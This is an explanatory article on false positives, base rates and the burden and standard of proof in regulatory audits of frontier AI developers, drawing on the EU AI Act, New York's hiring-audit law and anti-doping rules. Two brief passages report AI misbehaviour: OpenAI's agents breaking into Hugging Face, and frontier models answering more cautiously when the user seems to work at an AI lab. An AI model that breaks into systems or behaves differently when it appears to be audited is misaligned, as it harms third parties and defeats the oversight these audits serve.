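# Error thresholds and burden of proof in regulatory audits of frontier AI models

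## What an audit decides and how it can be wrong

In AI regulation, an audit is an independent check of whether a developer, or a model it has built, meets a stated requirement. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. A regulator that audits one of them must decide whether it complied, based on tests, documents and interviews. Any of these can be misleading, so the regulator will sometimes accuse a company that complied and sometimes clear one that did not. How often it makes each mistake depends partly on how good the tests are and partly on the regulator's own choices, such as how much evidence it requires before it acts and who has to supply it.

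### What auditors check, and who they are

In the most direct kind of audit, the auditor tests how a model behaves. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and warned that the result depended heavily on a scoring choice (METR, 2026). An auditor can also check whether a developer's safety claim is true, or whether the developer has followed its own published framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company watches for and the precautions it will take when a model reaches them.

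One review can answer several of these questions differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's account of the risks from AI systems that do AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had by then crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

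Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, express a requirement on a model's behaviour as a function g and say that a model f complies if and only if g(f) ≤ 0. For instance, if the rule caps the harm of any single output at a level η, then g(f) is the harm of the model's worst output minus η. An auditor cannot look up g(f) and has to infer from evidence, perhaps a few thousand prompts and the model's answers, whether the model complies.

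Cen and Alur regard "black-box" access, which lets an auditor send queries and read the outputs, as the minimum for a meaningful audit. It does not reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, so an auditor checking whether a company followed its framework also needs to read documents and talk to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers talking to people more important. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none.

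In late 2026, the outside evaluators at the largest American developers are mostly nonprofits and specialist firms working by agreement with the companies. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six members and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Some of their terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access that is "not comparable" to an employee's, with OpenAI approving the staff and deciding on requests to see more, though Transluce takes no payment from the company. California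 has passed laws to set standards for verification organisations and to register evaluators. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, worries that evaluators soften what they say so that developers will give them access again, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported. None of these evaluators is a regulator, and according to Krywko, the field had no standard as of September for what a rigorous audit involves.

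### The four outcomes

Suppose a regulator applies the same test to every developer and flags those whose results cross a threshold for suspicion. A flag is weaker than a finding that the developer broke the rule. Each audit has four possible outcomes, because the developer is either compliant or in violation, and is either flagged or not.

In a hypothetical example of these outcomes, a regulator audits 200 developers in a year. That is far more than the real number at the frontier, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Ten are in violation and 190 are compliant. The test flags 80% of the violators and 10% of the compliant developers.

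| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In violation | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Compliant | 19 (false positives) | 171 (true negatives) | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

If the regulator clears every developer without a flag, it misses the two violators in the "no flag" column. The 19 compliant developers with a flag count as falsely accused only if the regulator goes on to find them in violation, and a second look may clear many of them first.

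The false-positive rate is the share of compliant developers that the test flags, here 19 of 190, or 10%. The detection rate, which statisticians call power or sensitivity, is the share of violating developers that the test flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Each rate describes how the test performs on one group, and neither shows how large the two groups are. The regulator therefore also needs the base rate, the share of audited developers that are in violation, here 10 of 200, or 5%.

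### What a flag is worth

Of the 27 flagged developers in the table, 8 were flagged correctly and 19 did nothing wrong. A flagged developer therefore has about a 70% chance of being compliant, even though the test flags only 10% of compliant developers.

The false-positive rate is the probability that the test flags a compliant developer. An accused company or a judge cares about the probability that a flagged developer is compliant. The tempting answer confuses the two and so ignores the base rate, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy (lawyers know a courtroom version as the prosecutor's fallacy). In the example, there are 19 compliant developers for every violator, so flagged compliant developers outnumber flagged violators even though the test flags a much smaller share of compliant developers.

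With the same test, the share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many developers are in violation. If 100 of the 200 developers were in violation, the test would flag 80 of them along with 10 compliant ones, and 89% of flags would be right. If only two were in violation, about 7% of flags would be right. For a flagged developer to have just a 10% chance of innocence, roughly 53% of all the audited developers would have to be breaking the rule. A regulator of frontier AI has very little evidence for estimating its own base rate of violations, since there have been few audits, so it should probably work through several values.

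The likelihood ratio makes such calculations quicker. It is the number of times more probable a result is if there is a violation than if there is none. For a flag in the example it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. To update a belief, multiply the odds of a violation before the test by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Before the test, the odds that a developer is in violation are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A flag raises them to 8 to 19, which is the same as the earlier probability of 8 in 27. The absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22, which lowers the odds to 2 to 171. About 1.2% of the developers that pass are therefore in violation, compared with 5% of all those tested.

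A result that is equally probable with or without a violation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds of a violation, however alarming it looks. Much of the evidence about frontier AI is ambiguous. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, METR had extensive access to internal data and still reported that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Unless an auditor can argue that one interpretation is much more probable than the others, such evidence may have a ratio close to 1, and collecting more of it does little to change the odds. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the published version have less evidence to update on than METR did.

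### Moving the threshold, or improving the evidence

Most tests yield a score, such as the share of prompts to which a model gives a forbidden answer. Violators tend to score higher than compliant developers, but the two groups overlap because scores depend partly on chance. The regulator sets a threshold and flags every score above it.

Raising that line lowers the false-positive rate, which is the purpose, but it also lowers the detection rate, because some violators score between the old line and the new one. Lowering the line raises both rates. To see how much detection can fall as the false-positive rate falls, assume that the scores in the invented example follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 10% and 80% above. The counts are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

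| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Compliant developers flagged (of 190) | Violators flagged (of 10) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 20% | 90% | 38 | 9 | 19% |
| As in the example | 10% | 80% | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| Higher | 1% | 42% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 69% |

Compared with the middle row, the bottom row has 17 fewer compliant developers flagged and nearly four more violators missed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which cannot be determined from the test results. Cen and Alur call the false-positive rate that an auditor is willing to accept the audit's "tolerance". One standard approach in statistics is to set the tolerance first, then choose the decision rule with the highest detection rate among those that stay within it.

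The trade-off between the two errors holds only while the evidence stays the same. Better evidence reduces the overlap between the two groups of scores, so both error rates can fall together. Suppose the regulator in the example could run the test four times on each developer and average the scores. If the errors in the four runs were independent, averaging would halve the spread of each bell curve. The regulator could then keep the false-positive rate at 1% and detect about 97% of violators, compared with 42% from a single run at the same false-positive rate. Independence is a strong assumption here, because a flaw in the test's design would distort all four runs in the same direction.

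An auditor can also reduce errors without adding runs. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor who chooses each query based on previous answers will detect more violations, at the same false-positive rate, than one who fixes all the queries in advance. Wider access can help too, if the extra material differs between compliant and violating companies.

An auditor can have a very large body of evidence and still draw a conclusion with substantial error rates in both directions if the analysis of that evidence is unreliable. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI to investigate. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. According to *OpenAI's "independent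 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026), one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later described the agents' outputs as often wrong or overconfident.

The model itself can also make the two groups harder to tell apart. In August 2026 Transluce found that frontier models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and Krywko reports that they answered somewhat more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average. But if a violating model is more careful with auditors than with customers, its score moves towards the compliant range, and the detection rate drops even if the threshold stays the same.

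### When the test finds nothing

Many audits look for an event that should very rarely or never happen, such as a model giving usable instructions for a weapon. Often, the auditor tries n times and the event does not occur. The true rate could still be above zero, and a simple formula gives a rough idea of how high it might be.

If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate, which is about 3/n once n is in the dozens (the "rule of three"). After 300 trials without the event, the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a model that answered a million similar requests a day would still produce the event about a thousand times daily.

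The "95%" is easy to misread in the same way as the false-positive rate. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't make it 95% likely that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely high rates were to begin with. The rule also applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred near-copies of one prompt are not 300 independent trials, and a clean run on polite requests gives no bound for hostile ones.

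### Burden and standard of proof

A regulator must eventually turn a probability into a decision, and two easily confused legal rules govern that step. The burden of proof determines who must produce convincing evidence and who loses if nobody does. The standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be for the party with the burden to win.

When a developer has deleted its test logs and the remaining evidence points neither way, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof, even if the standard of proof is the same. The regulator loses if it has to prove a violation, and the developer loses if it has to prove compliance. Assigning the burden is similar to picking a null hypothesis, the statement statisticians treat as true until the evidence overturns it.

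Courts in the English-speaking world mostly use some version of the following standards:

- Under the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard (preponderance of the evidence in the United States), the party with the burden wins if its claim is more likely true than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence, which American courts require in some civil cases with graver consequences, such as many fraud claims, means evidence that makes the claim highly probable.
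- Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, means evidence that leaves no reasonable doubt about guilt.

Only the balance of probabilities translates neatly into a number, anything above 50%. Judges generally decline to put figures on the other two standards, but for illustration, take 75% for clear and convincing evidence and 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator that starts from the example's base rate of 5% then needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 19 for the balance of probabilities, 57 for clear and convincing evidence and 361 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. A single flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. On that evidence alone, the regulator could not properly find any of the 27 flagged developers in violation, even on the balance of probabilities, but it would have good reason to look at all of them again.

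Auditors seldom report their findings in a form that fits this scale. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold is a careful statement of uncertainty, but a regulator could not tell from the word "plausible" whether METR meant 20% or 60%. If the regulator had to prove the crossing on the balance of probabilities, 20% would fall well short. If Anthropic had to prove to the same standard that its models were still below the threshold, it would succeed if the chance of a crossing was 20% and fail if it was 60%.

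## Deciding who has to prove what

The evidence from an audit of frontier AI is often too thin to settle whether the developer complied, so the result depends on what the auditor presumed at the start. A regulator can presume that a developer complies until someone proves a violation, or that it doesn't comply until someone proves it does.

### Two null hypotheses

Cen and Alur describe this choice in statistical terms. As before, g expresses a requirement, and a model f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. An auditor who presumes compliance tests

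H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 against H₁: g(f) > 0

and reports that the model complies unless the evidence is strong enough to reject H₀. An auditor who presumes non-compliance swaps the hypotheses, tests

J₀: g(f) > 0 against J₁: g(f) ≤ 0

and reports a violation unless the evidence is strong enough to reject J₀.

Whichever null hypothesis the auditor tests, they limit the probability of rejecting it when it is true, often to 5%. They don't limit the probability of failing to reject a false null, which is what usually happens when there is little evidence. Choosing the null therefore also assigns the burden of proof, because whoever wants it rejected has to provide enough evidence.

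Suppose a model may give forbidden answers to at most 1% of a certain kind of request, and an auditor sends it 300 independent requests of that kind. An auditor who presumes compliance needs at least seven forbidden answers to find a violation, because a model exactly at the 1% cap would have less than a 5% chance of giving that many. An auditor who presumes non-compliance accepts the model only if it gives no forbidden answers. A model that gives between one and six therefore passes the first audit and fails the second on the same evidence.

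The table repeats the calculation for audits of different sizes. It also shows how often the regulator could prove a violation when a model's true rate is twice the permitted rate, and how often the developer could prove compliance when it is half the permitted rate.

| Requests | Forbidden answers that prove a violation | Chance of proving it if the true rate is 2% | Forbidden answers that still prove compliance | Chance of proving it if the true rate is 0.5% |
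|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 or more | 14% | Not possible | 0% |
| 300 | 7 or more | 39% | 0 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 40 or more | Over 99% | 20 or fewer | 92% |

Even a perfect record on 100 requests does not prove compliance, since a model at the cap would pass all 100 about 37% of the time. The result of a small audit therefore depends mostly on whether the auditor presumed compliance or noncompliance.

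How much the burden matters also depends on the standard of proof. In the invented example, a flagged developer is 70% likely to be compliant. If the standard is the balance of probabilities, the regulator has to clear that developer whoever carries the burden. If the standard is 95% certainty, neither side can prove its case. The regulator would have to clear all 27 flagged developers, including the eight violators, if it carried the burden, but all 27 would fail, including the 19 that complied, if the developers carried it.

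### Requirements that only one side can prove

Some requirements, such as the cap on the harm of a model's worst output, are much easier to disprove than to prove. A single output above the cap proves a violation, but thousands of outputs below it do not prove compliance, because the worst one may come from an input that nobody tried. To infer the worst case from a sample, the auditor needs assumptions about how the model behaves on untested inputs. Cen and Alur point out that without some such assumptions, an auditor cannot even define a test's error rates.

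If a rule says a model must never do something, developers cannot prove compliance by sampling alone, while a regulator with the burden of proof needs only one counterexample to show a violation. If the rule instead caps an average rate, like the 1% in the table, either side can prove its case with enough data. A legislator who wants developers to carry the burden should therefore probably write requirements as caps on average rates.

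### New York City's hiring law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. The law bars employers from using automated tools to score or screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public. City rules released in 2023 require the auditor to calculate, among other things, how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The audit must use enough historical data to be "statistically significant", but the rules don't specify a null hypothesis.

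Cen and Alur show that the omission matters because a statistical test can produce significant evidence only against its null hypothesis. If the null is that the tool is fair, and it is fair, the audit will reach significance only by chance, however much data it uses. An employer with a biased tool could then easily satisfy the rule as written by proving the bias, but an employer with a fair tool could not satisfy it.

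Reversing the null hypothesis would let a test of a fair tool reach significance, but only if the city also specified how much difference between groups it tolerates. A finite sample can't show that two selection rates are exactly equal, only that they differ by less than a stated margin. Cen and Alur write the fairness requirement in their framework this way.

The rules also give employers several ways to limit the data. They don't fix the period that the historical data must cover, and they let an employer leave data out if it discloses the omission. Auditors may not use inferred race or sex, so candidates who never stated one of these are left out of the analysis of that trait. Auditors may use artificial test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. Cen and Alur conclude that, under a presumption of fairness, the law gives employers a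 reason to release as little data as they can.

### Incentives to disclose

A frontier developer would face the same incentives. One model in the table breaks the 1% cap by giving forbidden answers 2% of the time. If the regulator has to prove the violation, that model's developer has an 86% chance of escaping when the auditor can send only 100 requests and almost no chance when the auditor can send 3,000. The developer would therefore gain a lot from tight limits on access. A compliant developer would gain something too, since an auditor who receives no data cannot make a false accusation.

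If developers have to prove compliance, the one with the 0.5% rate wants the larger audit, which raises its chance of doing so from 22% to 92%. Cen and Alur go little further than concluding that a developer presumed non-compliant has a reason to supply evidence. But its incentive is to supply favourable evidence, so moving the burden leads it to select evidence instead of staying silent. It can make a violating model look compliant by choosing which tests to run and which results to hand over.

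Auditors can partly correct for that. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that in more thorough audits the auditor should rerun a sample of the developer's internal evaluations to check that the company ran them as described. They expect such audits to catch cherry-picked results, but not long-running concealment. Requiring developers to report every relevant test, including those with unfavorable results, would also help, as long as the auditor has some way to learn about tests they leave out.

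### Refused access and missing logs

If a party destroys or withholds evidence that it should have produced, the court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the evidence would have hurt that party. For lost electronic records, US federal courts allow this only when the party intended to keep them from the other side, so careless deletion is not enough. Under the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software, courts presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, but the defendant can rebut the presumption.

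A regulator could treat a refusal as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50% of violators and 5% of compliant developers refuse to hand over their logs. The ratio is 10, so from a base rate of 5%, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to about 34%. That's too low for a finding even on the balance of probabilities. If the same developer also has a flag, and refusals are independent of flags within each group, the combined ratio is 80 and the chance rises to 81%.

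Those figures depend heavily on how often compliant developers refuse, which they may do to protect trade secrets, customer data or the security of the model. If 25% of compliant developers refused, the ratio would drop to 2, and the chance of a violation after both a refusal and a flag would be 46%.

The regulator can influence that share. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A developer that turns down such an offer has fewer innocent explanations for refusing, so its refusal is stronger evidence. Similarly, missing logs are weak evidence unless a rule had told developers which records to keep and for how long.

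Another option is to make the refusal itself a violation, so the regulator doesn't have to guess what the logs contained. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI models, has been able to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines since August 2, 2026. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request for documents or denying access to a model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the underlying rules, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the fine for refusing were much lower, a company that had broken the rules would be better off withholding the evidence.

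### The case for putting the burden on developers

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president on technology policy, said in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner. It also quoted the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which want companies to prove that their products "are not harmful". Proving a specific claim is a very different task from proving harmlessness, and much of the dispute about the burden of proof comes from confusing the two.

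*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme in which developers carry the burden of proof, similar to aircraft certification and drug approval. Developers would need the regulator's permission before training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results.

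The main argument for such schemes is that developers hold the evidence. They know how they trained a model, which tests it failed and what they changed afterwards, while a regulator starts with almost nothing. A regulator with the power to demand documents could carry the burden itself, but only where the documents exist and it knows to ask for them. Brundage and colleagues expect even an audit lasting several months to miss undisclosed training runs. A developer that never runs a worrying test also has no results to hand over, and if the regulator carries the burden, the developer gains by not running it. The argument therefore seems to hold, at least for evidence that only the developer can create.

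Another argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that some of the harm would be irreversible. Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, the developer's safeguards no longer constrain how the thief uses it. The harm from mistakenly clearing a dangerous model may therefore be permanent, whereas a safe model held back by mistake can still be released later. But irreversibility alone doesn't show that developers should have to prove anything. The regulator could keep the burden and have the power to suspend a release while it investigates, or it could need less evidence when the potential harm is severe. Suspension works only if the regulator learns about the model in time, and it doesn't address models that a company uses only internally. Some duty on developers to tell the regulator about those models seems hard to avoid.

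Supporters can also point out that developers already argue for their systems' safety in safety cases, which Brundage and colleagues describe as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify the safety of a system. A developer might claim that a model cannot give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. It would break this into smaller claims, such as that the model fails certain laboratory-planning tasks and that its filters block the relevant requests, and attach test results to each. An auditor can then challenge each claim separately. This format suits placing the burden of proof on developers, because a gap in the argument counts against the company that wrote it.

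A safety case is still advocacy by the party with the most to gain from its conclusion, so its value as proof depends on how much of it someone else has checked. It also doesn't settle how safe is safe enough, which the regulator has to decide regardless of who carries the burden of proof.

### The case for putting the burden on regulators

Critics of placing the burden of proof on developers object that nobody can prove the absence of danger. However many trials an auditor runs without seeing a failure, the upper bound on the true failure rate never reaches zero. This objection holds if regulators demand proof of harmlessness, but it is weaker if they set a maximum failure rate, because a developer can meet that requirement with a large enough sample, as the table showed. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of requests that someone thought to test.

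If nobody can satisfy the requirement, the critics continue, the burden amounts to a ban. The scheme in *Certified Safe* partly addresses this objection by replacing a general demand for safety with a finite list of requirements and an experiment for each. But *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments among the major obstacles to its proposal. And because the field still lacks a standard for rigorous audits, a developer cannot know in advance what would satisfy a regulator. For now, a duty to prove safety in general would leave the outcome largely to the regulator's discretion. This problem wouldn't arise if developers instead had to prove particular claims, such as that they ran the tests in their own frameworks before release.

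Another worry is that only large companies could afford to meet the burden of proof. NTIA thought it impractical to require certification for all AI systems and reported fears that mandatory licensing would favour incumbents. One commenter, the startup group Engine, warned of a "regulatory moat". OpenAI, an incumbent, told the agency that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models.

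The direct cost of an audit is probably not the main problem for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues estimated, with very high uncertainty, that a multi-month audit would cost around $1 million or more. *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that the most capable models cost over $100 million to train, so the audit would add about 1%. For a small company adapting an existing model, $1 million could be prohibitive, which is a reason to limit the burden to the largest developers. Delay is a stronger objection. The International Center for Law & Economics told NTIA that licensing could slow the correction of errors in products already on the market. If so, a rule meant to keep dangerous models off the market would also keep flawed ones in use for longer.

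The remaining objection is that people accused of wrongdoing are normally presumed innocent, and a company facing a large fine can reasonably ask for something similar. Sport is harsher and holds athletes strictly liable for banned substances found in their bodies. But fining every developer that can't prove its compliance would mean falsely accusing the 19 compliant developers that failed in the invented example.

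Advocates of approval schemes can reply that withholding permission is not a punishment. A new driver has to pass a test before driving alone, and nobody takes this as an accusation. The reply is fair, but refusing to let a company release a model that cost $100 million could hurt it more than many fines would. That is an argument for giving the company reasons, a hearing and an appeal. It doesn't mean the regulator must prove a violation before refusing permission, as it should have to before imposing a fine.

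So the burden can reasonably differ from one decision to the next, even for the same model. Cen and Alur also say that the choice of null may vary with the context, and that a regulator might reverse the null where its own burden is too heavy.

### How the EU divides the burden

The EU AI Act places the burden of proof on developers, which it calls providers, on the specific question of whether a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Providers of models in this class have extra duties, such as evaluating the models and reducing the risks they find.

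*Article 51* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, classifies a model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The presumption is therefore about the model's capabilities, and the systemic-risk classification follows from it.

The provider can contest the classification. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or it learns that the model will. The notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if those arguments are insufficient.

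In its guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) states that the provider should bear the burden of producing evidence against the presumption. The standard is demanding because the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider might submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks and needs continuous mitigation.

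Presenting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been misleading. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the Commission's file. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

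The presumption shares out the burden well because the fact that triggers it is fairly easy to establish. Providers plan their use of computing power before training starts, and the guidelines expect them to estimate it then. A provider gains little by failing to notify the Commission, which can classify the model anyway and may fine the provider for the failure. Wrongly applying the presumption also does less harm than a false accusation would, because the provider of a harmless model has to do extra safety work but is not found to have broken the law.

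For models that don't meet the threshold, the Commission has to act first. It can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The burden then shifts to the provider, which can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed and must give reasons that are objective, detailed and new.

Once a model is in the class, the provider still has to show that it meets its duties. It can do this by following an approved code of practice. If it chooses other means, it has to argue that they are adequate, and the Commission assesses the argument.

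### How much access a conclusion needs

What can be proved depends on what the auditor was able to see, no matter who carries the burden of proof. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At each higher level, the auditor needs more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | Typical duration | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
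|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, sample logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
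| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks |

The two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are much less likely to catch fraud. They also allow what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about what it examined but still reaches the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a developer may have a well-controlled public model but use a riskier one internally. Or it may change a filter or add a tool after the audit, so customers no longer use the system the auditor tested.

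An AAL-1 audit of a few weeks might conclude that the auditor "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding is enough when the regulator presumes the developer compliant, but it shouldn't be when the developer has to prove compliance, because the auditor has only failed to reject the null hypothesis. The developer would then need a positive conclusion, which takes far more access to reach for a whole company. Brundage and colleagues' example for AAL-3 is confirming from records of computing use that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size.

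A violation can be much easier to establish. If an AAL-1 auditor sees a model produce a working cyberweapon that the rules forbid, the auditor needs no further access to show that the model can make one.

The levels do not come with error rates. A regulator that wants 95% certainty cannot tell whether AAL-2 or AAL-3 provides it, so it would have to set the required level by judgement, taking into account what auditors can deliver. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become so by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. On that assessment, a law that made developers prove they had no hidden training runs would, for now, require a certification that hardly any auditor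 could honestly give.

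## How sport sets its standard of proof

Sport has run a system of inspection and punishment for decades, and athletes facing bans have challenged almost every part of it, including who has to prove what and how often the tests are wrong. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was founded in 1999 and is funded equally by governments and the sports movement. It writes the World Anti-Doping Code, which sports federations and national anti-doping bodies adopt as their own rules. The current version dates from 2021. WADA approved its successor in December 2025, according to Sport Integrity Australia's *2027 Code and International Standards*, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same standard of proof.

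### From the sample to the hearing

An officer collects blood or urine from an athlete and divides it between two bottles, A and B. A WADA-accredited laboratory tests the A sample first. If the result is positive, the laboratory reports an "adverse analytical finding", which indicates a possible violation but does not yet establish one.

For most prohibited substances, any reported quantity counts as a violation. Others have a decision limit, a measured value that the sample must exceed before the laboratory reports it. If the rules tolerate a certain amount of a substance, the decision limit is set slightly above that amount to allow for measurement error. If the body makes the substance, as it does with growth hormone, WADA must choose a level that almost no clean athlete would reach.

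The athlete can then have the B sample tested. WADA's *Redline 2021 World Anti-Doping Code and 2027 World Anti-Doping Code* lists what counts as sufficient proof that a substance was present. Usually, a positive A sample is enough if the B sample confirms it or the athlete waives the second test. A laboratory can also split a single sample and use one part to confirm the other.

The B sample protects athletes from some errors but not others. If the laboratory contaminated the A sample, the B sample should come out clean. But both bottles hold the same blood or urine, so an athlete with an unusual natural level will probably test positive twice. Peter Kootstra, a specialist in laboratory accreditation, complains in *Toying with Athletes* (Whitworth and van Geel, 2013) that the same laboratory repeats the test with the same method and instruments, changing only the analyst.

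### Comfortable satisfaction and strict liability

An athlete who disputes a doping charge gets a hearing before a panel, and international-level athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) requires the anti-doping body to establish the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which must bear in mind how serious the allegation is. This standard is stricter than the balance of probabilities but less strict than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Code doesn't express it as a percentage, but a comment in the Code compares it to the standard most countries use for professional misconduct.

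The anti-doping body's burden of proof is lighter than it sounds because it doesn't have to prove intent, which is often the hardest thing to prove. Athletes are strictly liable for what is in their samples. If a prohibited substance is present, the panel must find a violation even if the athlete took it by accident, and fault affects only the penalty.

The Code also presumes that the laboratory did its work properly and that its methods are sound. Athletes can challenge both presumptions, and the burden then moves back and forth:

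| What is in dispute | Who has to prove it | How convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| The substance was in the sample | Anti-doping body | Comfortable satisfaction |
| An approved method or decision limit is scientifically unsound | Athlete | Balance of probabilities |
| The laboratory departed from its required procedures | Athlete | Balance of probabilities |
| The departure could have caused the positive result | Athlete | It "could reasonably have caused" the result |
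| The departure did not cause the positive result | Anti-doping body | Comfortable satisfaction |

This seems a sensible way to treat laboratory errors. An athlete can learn from the records that a technician skipped a step, but can rarely show what the test result would have been otherwise. The Code therefore requires the athlete to show only that the error could plausibly have caused the result. The anti-doping body, which has the scientists, must then rule that out.

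Athletes gain little by withholding evidence. Refusing to give a sample without a compelling reason is itself a violation, as are three missed tests or failures to file whereabouts information within twelve months. If an athlete refuses to attend the hearing and answer questions, the panel may draw an adverse inference. An AI regulator might use both remedies against a developer that withholds its logs.

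### The Athlete Biological Passport

Some doping leaves no foreign substance to find. An athlete who re-injects their own stored blood, for example, gains red blood cells without taking any drug. In 2009, WADA introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, which records measurements from an athlete's successive samples. Its blood part tracks markers such as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen.

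A statistical model predicts the range for each new measurement. At first it relies on other athletes' values. As results accumulate, it gives more weight to the athlete's own history, and the range usually narrows.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, athletes' long-term haemoglobin levels average 15 grams per decilitre with a standard deviation of 0.9, and each athlete's readings vary around their own level with a standard deviation of 0.5. For an athlete with no previous readings, 99% of readings should fall between about 12.3 and 17.7. After five readings that average 14, the 99% range for the next one narrows to about 12.7 to 15.5. A reading of 16 would then be an outlier for this athlete, though it would be unremarkable for a new one.

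WADA's model flags a blood value outside the athlete's 99% range, so about one clean athlete in a hundred is flagged at any given test. That rate would be far too high for imposing sanctions, but it is acceptable for screening because a flag only sends the profile to an expert who doesn't know the athlete's name. The expert considers explanations other than doping, such as illness, altitude or a badly handled sample. Under the 2021 rules, the case goes further only if three experts agree that doping is the likely explanation, and the athlete has a chance to offer another one.

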